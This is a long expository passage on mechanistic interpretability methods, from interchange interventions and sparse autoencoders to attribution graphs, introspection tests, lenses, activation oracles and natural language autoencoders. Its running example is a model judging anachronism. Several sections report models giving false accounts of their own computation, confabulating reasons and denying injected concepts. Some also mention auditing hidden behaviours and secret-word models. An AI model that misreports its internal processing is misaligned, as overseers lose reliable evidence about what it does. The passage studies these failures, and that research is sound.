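| Eisenhower sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Lincoln sentence | −1 | 0 |
| Lincoln after a swap along (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 |

Swapping either number alone would have no effect, because nothing in the model uses the first and the second is the same in both runs. But along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the Eisenhower activation has a component of 0.71 and the Lincoln activation has a component of −0.71. Swapping this component adds the difference, 1.41, times the direction to the Lincoln activation, which raises both of its numbers by 1. The model now answers "No", as if Lincoln had become a modern figure, through a pathway that neither sentence normally activates.

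Makelov and colleagues found examples of this illusion in a task about identifying people in a sentence and in the recall of facts. They expect it to be common among the neurons of feed-forward layers, because many directions in the neuron values don't affect the layer's output. In Gemma 4 E4B, this is true of at least 7,680 dimensions, because a feed-forward layer compresses 10,240 neuron values to 2,560 numbers. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion. They also give a successful example, a direction that encodes the position of a name, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model processes it.

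Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using dimensions that later layers do not read does not by itself make a result false. A direction can encode a feature and still lie partly in those dimensions, so having both a read part and an unread part does not show that the direction is an illusion.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) discuss this reply but describe a related problem that does not depend on unread dimensions. It can arise whenever one direction distinguishes the inputs and another changes the output, even if the model never connects the two. They searched a small language model for an absurd rule, that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural verbs, and found a direction that made the model appear to follow the rule. Their method was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and they prove that under stricter conditions rotations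 alone can produce the same effect.

A more worrying case involved a plausible rule, carrying a one when adding two-digit numbers. Sutter and colleagues found what looked like this step in Llama-3.1-8B, and swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other parts of the model could have compensated, but the model probably did not need those dimensions.

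A search for anachronism could go wrong in the same way, by combining a direction that distinguishes old names from modern ones with another that favours "Yes". One way to check is to remove the resulting direction. If the model still detects anachronisms just as well, it probably was not relying on that direction.

### Maps that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search normally rotates the activation before a swap and reverses the rotation afterwards. Researchers call the function that transforms the activation, here a rotation, an alignment map. In an earlier study, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm can be made to fit any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every layer has, for each possible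 output, an activation that produces it.

Roughly, this works because the map can do the computation itself. Every input has its own activation, so a flexible enough map can identify the input and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. A swap then creates a combination that may not match any ordinary input, but the map can convert it back into whichever activation produces the answer the algorithm predicts.

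In experiments, flexible maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, which was to work out who receives something in a short story about two people. A researcher using the same method could therefore appear to find a comparison of dates in a model that has learned nothing about dates.

This proof does not apply if only linear maps are allowed, but parasite features remain possible. Linear maps may also miss anything the model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

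Their own results suggest a partial answer, because the flexible map did badly when the test stories used names that had not appeared in training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their reply on this kind of generalization. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to help with. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task.

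Held-out people and technologies are therefore as important for testing interventions as for testing probes. If a direction found with Lincoln and the microphone represents dates, it should also work for Darwin and the petrol car without further training.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss a requirement from the philosophy of mind, that something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. A model's mistakes can therefore be useful evidence. Suppose a probe indicates that a model dates the traffic cone to 1890, about fifty years too early. If the model uses that date, it should accept a traffic cone in a photograph from 1910 but reject one in a photograph from 1880. Shifting the activation to the 1940s should make it reject both.

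## Finding features without labels

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought of and labelled. Suppose a model has no single concept of anachronism but tracks the most recent invention mentioned so far. A researcher who trained an anachronism probe might never discover this. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The researcher then has to work out what each direction means.

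### How the dictionary is learned

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

A decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features that are above zero:

x̂ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ after d₀ is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimize the average of

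|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the other is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the network from having many features active at once. Without the penalty, the network could rebuild activations from thousands of features, none of which would need to mean anything. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token.

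The penalty also makes features read as weaker than they are. If x contains only one feature, at strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so a feature present at strength 20 would read as 17.5, and one weaker than 2.5 would read as zero. For comparison, their rescaling would give activations in a model with 2,560 dimensions a typical length of about 51. If the model only weakly represents that something is wrong with the Lincoln sentence, that feature could be missing from the list.

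### How features get their names

To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, usually by asking a language model. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one common method shows the labelling model 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations.

Researchers can test a feature's label by using it to predict when the feature will fire on new text, as in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), GPT-5 did this for one feature in 24 new cases. Its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the real activations, so the label accounted for less than half of the variation, even though the prompt highlighted the three tokens where the feature fired most.

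A feature's label tends to fit its strongest activations best. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature fires on every text that matches its label than whether the label matches the texts it fires on.

### Centuries, periods and a search for anachronism

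Features for historical time are easy to find. Neuronpedia lists one from the middle of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. It is labelled "references to specific centuries" and fires on about one token in 3,600. According to the site, the next tokens the feature makes more likely include "Century", "Fox" and "FOX", so some of its activations probably come from the film studio 20th Century Fox.

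Neuronpedia labels a feature two layers later "words related to historical periods or eras". The tokens the feature promotes most are "icals" and "icity", which complete "periodicals" and "periodicity". It may well respond to the word "period" whether or not the text is about history.

Gemma 3 27B, a much larger Google model, has features that Neuronpedia labels "historical centuries" and "ancient civilizations and history". The second fires on words such as "Greece", "Rome" and "centuries". A model could use a feature like that to apply stereotypes about an era, but it wouldn't help the model determine whether Lincoln died before the microphone was invented.

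In an exploratory experiment, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) trained a dictionary of only 100 features on GPT-2's attention heads, using sentences such as "The war lasted from 1807 to 18". The features separated the centuries almost perfectly. But every sentence contained the digits of its century, so the features may encode those digits rather than when the war took place.

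A search of Neuronpedia and the research literature up to December 2026 found no feature that anyone has shown to represent anachronism. The closest label on Neuronpedia is "anachronistic or anarchism", for a feature in an early layer of Gemma 3 27B. Those words have similar spellings but unrelated meanings, so the feature probably detects a string of letters. Another Neuronpedia label, for a Gemma 2 feature, is about "being in the wrong place and time", but it could just describe the stock phrase "in the wrong place at the wrong time". A third feature has one label that describes an idea, "phrases that express impossibility or challenge", and another that describes particular words, "impossible to, cannot".

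Labels can disagree much more than that. Neuronpedia shows three labels for one Gemma 3 feature, each from a different labelling model: names in many languages, technical descriptions of network communication, and Slavic patronymics like "ovich".

### Testing a label

Even a feature simply labelled "anachronism" could be responding to the word, to discussions of historical mistakes, or to the mistakes themselves. The texts that activate it most might not settle the question, because a review that complains about anachronisms in a film often contains all three. A researcher would need sentences that separate them:

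| Sentence | If it detects the word | If it detects discussion of mistakes | If it detects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anachronism" has eleven letters. | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Critics complained that the film gave Caesar a wristwatch. | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Lincoln turned on the microphone at Gettysburg. | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Eisenhower turned on the microphone at Gettysburg. | Silent | Silent | Silent |

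The Eisenhower sentence matters because a feature for microphones or for Gettysburg would fire on it too. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* finds that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and applies the same principle by testing them on sentences that are similar to the activating ones but should not activate the feature.

A feature that passes would still only be a good detector, so the researcher would also have to steer the model with it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) shows why. Many of the features it found to predict a model's errors on multiple-choice questions were tied to the topic, the format or the layout of the options. The HalluSAE features predicted errors and strongly affected the model's preferences between answers, but 95.5 percent of the active units failed the study's check for such artefacts.

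### What dictionaries miss

Part of every activation is missing from the dictionary's account of it. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35 percent unexplained. Larger dictionaries also wasted more of their entries on "dead" features, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Still in use |
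|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

What counts as one feature depends on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. One GPT-2 layer has a feature for "historical periods or eras" and another that Neuronpedia labels "references to historical periods or epochs". These might be two parts of one concept, or just features for the words "period" and "era". If a model's concept of anachronism were split into separate features for clothing, weapons and electronics, no single feature would detect all three kinds.

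In feature absorption, which is harder to notice, a general feature fails to fire on some examples because a more specific feature already represents the same information there. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation at "Lincoln" contains a direction for the nineteenth century and a perpendicular one for Lincoln himself, each at strength 10. Using a separate feature for each direction adds 20λ to the loss. A single "Lincoln" feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation at strength 14.1, which adds only 14.1λ.

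The dictionary can hold only a limited number of features for specific people, so the most famous people are the most likely to get one. A feature for the nineteenth century might then fire on Lydia Koidula but not on Lincoln. Anyone who looked only at that feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent when Lincoln lived.

The features a dictionary contains also depend on chance. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Dictionaries with 131,000 features shared only about 30 percent of them. A feature that appears in one run but not another could still correspond to something in the model, but it can't be part of a unique list of the model's concepts. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also score well on common measures of quality, so a good score is weak evidence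 that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

### Comparisons with simple probes

If dictionaries recover a model's concepts, a classifier built from a few of their features should do well, especially when labelled examples are scarce. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those features alone. They then checked whether a researcher who picked the best method on validation data would do better if these probes were added to the options.

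With plenty of examples, the researcher would have picked a dictionary probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would have fallen slightly. Dictionary probes also gave no meaningful advantage when examples were few, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. Eight further tests changed the kind of text after training, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes on the full activation usually performed better on the changed text.

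Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. No single feature was enough to detect harmful requests, even in the training data. About 20 features together were enough there, but they did clearly worse on the new kinds of request. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the dictionary left out some of the information about harmful intent. The team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority but kept sparse autoencoders as a tool.

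Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, objected that such comparisons test the wrong thing, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalize better. A classifier that uses many concepts can be more reliable than one that uses a few. Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers, replied that the size of the gap still suggested the dictionaries did not contain the right concepts. Nanda also thought most of the impressive uses of dictionaries were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Marks attributes only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He expects more from correcting known problems that labelled data cannot isolate, such as a classifier's unwanted reliance on gender.

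Some evidence suggests that dictionaries help with discovery. Using dictionaries, Smith and colleagues quickly found that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected these differences before the comparison, and the correction may have helped the ordinary probes. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple probes could expose faults in a dataset about as well as dictionaries could.

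To discover features related to anachronism, a researcher might list those that are active on the Lincoln sentence but not on the Eisenhower one. If the list included an unexpected feature, such as one for alternate history, the researcher could write new sentences to test it. A feature's absence from the list would be much weaker evidence than its presence, because dictionaries miss many of the model's features.

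### Newer dictionaries

Several newer designs address particular faults. Matryoshka autoencoders contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each has to rebuild the activation by itself. A specific feature is then less likely to absorb a general one, because the small dictionary needs the general feature. Smith and colleagues considered this design a substantial improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, uses it.

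Other designs use the order of the text. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard dictionaries find too many features for punctuation and single words because they treat each token separately. Their method reserves a fifth of its features for broader meaning and adds a loss term that favors similar values for those features from one token to the next. On a text that switched from Newton's *Principia* to a genetics question and then to the Bhagavad Gita, these features followed the changes of subject smoothly, while a Matryoshka dictionary's most active features changed with almost every token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* goes further and learns a separate timescale for each feature.

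This could help with anachronisms in longer texts. The year a novel is set in stays relevant for hundreds of pages, while a microphone may appear in only one sentence.

### Transcoders

A dictionary of this kind describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a similar network trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, again using only a few active features. Each feature therefore approximates part of the layer's computation.

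*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore represent a concept that persists through ten layers, instead of ten separate features.

They then replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with the transcoder's features. The resulting "replacement model" chose the same next token as the original for 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

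Since half the answers differ, the replacement model alone is a poor guide to any particular prompt. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention weights at their values in the original model. The outputs then match exactly, but they would match however bad the transcoder was, because the errors added back would make up the difference. The match therefore doesn't establish that the features compute the answer in the same way as the original model.

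### Attribution graphs

With attention fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, leading from the words of the prompt to one output token. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has a feature for old-fashioned people using modern devices, which fires only if its total input exceeds 2:

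| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nineteenth-century person" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "recent device" | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | | | 2.8 |

The feature fires for Lincoln and the microphone but stays off for Eisenhower, where the total is only 1.6. Judging anachronism can require this kind of nonlinear combination, and the graph would identify its inputs. If the inputs were broad eras, as they are here, the model would be using stereotypes. Inputs closer to individual years would make it more plausible that the model compares dates.

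Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a made-up acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to a feature for saying "DAG". Each path passes through features that promote the word's first letter.

A full graph is too large to read, because about a hundred features are active at each token and even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 percent. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a person groups similar features and labels the groups.

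The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing a feature in that model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the graphs suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts a line of verse. After a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the next line began. When the researchers suppressed that feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results of most of their interventions broadly agreed with the graphs, though some did not.

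### What the graphs leave out

The most serious gap for anachronism is that the method does not explain why a model attends where it does. A graph can show that information about Lincoln reached the word "microphone", but not why an attention head moved it there. In the acronym example, the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. If a model detected a clash by attending more strongly to names from a different period, the graph would miss the most important step.

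A path also cannot be traced back past the transcoder's errors, which appear in the graph as sources of influence but have nothing leading into them. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that, even on short and simple prompts, their method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation. In 2025, understanding the graph for a single prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

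Each graph covers only one output on one prompt, so a graph for Lincoln might not apply to Darwin. In principle, the weights between features could show what all such cases have in common. But many of these weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found the weights harder to interpret than individual graphs, although they used them to work out how a model adds small numbers.

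### The method in 2026

The tools have become much easier to get. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia offers ready-made dictionaries for recent open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a small Gemma 3 model that accepts images. In principle, this could help explain why models recognize a traffic cone in an old photograph but accept the scene. Human experts still work out the final circuit.

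Some researchers doubt that a learned dictionary is needed. Arora and colleagues found that a model's own feed-forward neurons describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. This avoids training a dictionary and the errors a dictionary introduces. In Tigges and colleagues' work on neurons, descriptions also passed a harder test than most feature labels are given. A model used each description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real values undid 73 percent of the reversible damage from switching the neuron off.

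Neurons may also be useful for discovery. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and that adding a neuron's output to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods.

Dictionaries still have a clearer purpose in the residual stream, where Linsefors expects superposition. The stream stores dates and other facts that attention has copied between tokens, and no single neuron has to correspond to any of them.

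## Translating activations into words

Probes, dictionaries and attribution graphs all require a person to work out what a direction or a feature means. Asking the model would be much easier, but its answer may not describe how it recognized the anachronism. If someone asks a chatbot how it knew that the Lincoln sentence was anachronistic, it will probably reply that Lincoln died in 1865, before anyone had built a practical microphone. As with written reasoning, the model may have recalled those dates only while writing its reply.

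Models sometimes misdescribe their own calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The attribution graph had one path that estimated the sum and another that found its last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. It presumably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, while training left it free to add in some other way.

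### Injected concepts

An explanation such as "Lincoln died first" can be accurate without being grounded. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a self-description grounded if it would change when the internal state it describes changed. Lindsey tested this by changing the state directly. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activation after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether Claude detected an injected thought.

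At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. When it succeeded, it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. It may still have invented the rest of its description, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

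In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to Claude's activations from before the answer, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. A model's explanation can therefore depend on a real internal state and still be false.

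Later work suggests that noticing a disturbance and identifying it are largely separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9 percent of trials at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of trials at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Injections also made it more likely to answer Yes to strange questions. With one strong injection, it said 29 percent of the time that it felt as if it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

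In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise push the model towards answering No. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. A model's denial that it noticed anything is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing.

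Something similar could happen with the Lincoln sentence. A model might detect that something is wrong, and only then identify the microphone as the most likely cause. Its explanation would sound the same as if it had compared the dates.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model usually denied injections that had left clear signs in its activations. They found the signs with the **logit lens**, one of the simplest ways to turn an activation into words. It applies the output matrix, which the model uses only on its last activation, to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

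p = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here W is the output matrix, h is the activation and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The list tends to make sense in late layers but is often gibberish in early ones, because later layers would still change the activation a great deal.

The **Jacobian lens** adds a correction for those later layers. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer they computed a matrix J that estimates how a small change in each number of the activation would affect each number of the final activation, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. The formula becomes

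p = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The top tokens are those that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context. In Gemma 4 E4B, J would be a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix for each layer. If J is the identity matrix, the formula is the same as for the logit lens.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time.

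When Claude only had to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. So a model can use information about time that the lens does not show, and asking about dates can itself make date words appear there.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude a Spanish passage with a French sentence in it. When they swapped the Spanish direction for the French one, Claude changed its answer about the passage's language but still detected the switch between languages. A model might likewise detect that a microphone does not fit 1863 without relying on any representation that the lens can put into words.

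The lens can list only concepts that have a single token. Gemma splits years into digits, so "1863" could never appear as one entry. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the list does not show how its concepts are related. If "Lincoln", "microphone", "earlier" and "later" all appeared, a reader would not know whether the model represented Lincoln or the microphone as earlier.

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets anyone try the method on open-weight models, though the method may not suit small ones. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. Gurnee and colleagues worked with much larger models and say they do not know how the structure they found depends on model size.

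### Activation oracles

A list of words still needs interpreting. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model under study. They give it a question preceded by placeholder tokens, rescale the activations to match the magnitude of the residual stream at those tokens, and add them to it there.

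Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions that the original model had received, such as what tone it should take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. The last kind needs no labels, so it can be made from any text.

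One test of the oracles used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle given only the activations named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from these fine-tuned models.

The secret word matters because an oracle can draw on its own training. Suppose a researcher gives it the activation at "microphone" and asks, "When did the speaker die?" If the oracle can detect only that the speaker is Lincoln, it can still answer 1865, because it learned that date in training. A better test would train the original model on facts about an invented senator who died in 1865 and keep those facts out of the oracle's training. A correct answer would then be good evidence that the activation contains the date.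 But if the oracle correctly answered "Is the microphone an anachronism?", either model could have compared the senator's lifetime with the invention of the microphone.

The wording of a question also influences the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewordings moved oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, and that the oracles confidently invented answers. A question that mentions anachronism suggests an obvious answer for the oracle to invent.

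### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that asks no specific question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The **verbalizer** turns an activation into a short text, and the **reconstructor** turns the text back into an activation. If the text carries enough information, the rebuilt activation should be close to the original. Training repeats these steps:

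1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes several descriptions of it.
2. The reconstructor reads each description and produces an activation.
3. The training program scores each description by how close that activation is to the original.
4. The program adjusts the verbalizer to make high-scoring descriptions more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

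The two models share one loss, the average of

|h − R(z)|²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is what the reconstructor makes of it. To report progress, the researchers compare this error with that of a crude guess:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

At 0.7, for example, the remaining error is 30 percent of the crude guess's error.

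The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. They therefore begin with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this step alone, the reconstructions explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

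Reinforcement learning (the repeated scoring and adjusting in the list above) then raises the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the figure from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

The explanations are often informative, and they can reveal things that nobody would have thought to train a probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian appeared in explanations of its activations long before it began to answer, which suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

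### Editing an explanation

To check that the explanations relate to what the model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet in which Claude plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". In the explanation at the end of the first line, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into activations. The researchers then added the difference between the two to Claude's activation at the line break, which is a form of steering.

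It worked about half the time. In those cases, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though some of its lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have promoted that word. A further experiment partly answers this objection. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalized, without supplying the answer, and odd answers became much more common. However, small changes to the prompt could also change how often Claude gave even numbers, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

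In an explanation of the Lincoln sentence, a researcher could change "a device from the 1870s" to "a device from the 1840s" and see whether the answer changes from Yes to No. But the reconstructor consists of the model's own layers, up to the one whose activation it rebuilds, so it might compare the edited dates itself and add the result to the activation. The answer would then change even if the original model had never compared any dates.

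A short test sentence creates another difficulty because the verbalizer can copy it. The training texts are too long to fit in an explanation, but the Lincoln sentence would fit easily. If the verbalizer wrote it out word for word, the reconstruction could be excellent even though the explanation revealed nothing new, because the reconstructor would process the same words through the same layers.

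### False claims about Korean records

The explanation of the couplet also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is nowhere in the prompt, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. To study invented details like this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had a smaller Claude model check each claim in the explanations against the text.

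The explanation of one text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, or annals of the Joseon dynasty. In general, claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, and the false details were usually related to the subject.

An explanation that gets the theme right is useful for most purposes, but judging anachronism requires the specific entity and date. Suppose an explanation correctly mentions a telephone and a nineteenth-century president called Harrison, without identifying which one. The telephone would be an anachronism for William Henry Harrison, who died in 1841, decades before it was invented, but not for his grandson Benjamin, who lived until 1901.

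The theme of an explanation also doesn't show how the model reached its judgment. Broad claims such as "nineteenth-century politics, modern device" are the most likely to be true, but the model could have either compared dates or relied on stereotypes of the era. Details such as "died 1865, invented 1877" would suggest that it compared dates, but they are the least reliable part of an explanation.

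The researchers ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. For the Lincoln sentence, though, a claim about the clash could recur only from "microphone" onwards.

Another check deletes a claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. Both checks also concern claims about the text, and rereading the text can't confirm a claim about the model's processing, such as "the model is comparing two dates."

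Explanations seem to invent things more often for some models than for others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased in autoencoders for open-weight models. Chen slowed the increase by rewarding descriptions that capture the full range of activations they could fit, instead of a single one. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that most of the named entities in the explanations were false in an informal test on one Qwen model.

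### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A more basic criticism is that an accurate reconstruction does not require a true description. Zhang and Turner tested this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) by changing the descriptions used for the warm start. An autoencoder started on entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3 percent of the statements it produced were implausible.

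This is possible because the reconstructor only has to learn which description goes with which activation. If the verbalizer always wrote "a submarine surfaces" for texts about Lincoln, the reconstructor could learn to produce a Lincoln activation from that phrase.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information lies mostly in the meaning rather than the exact wording. But "a submarine surfaces" would also pass this test, because it means the same thing in French.

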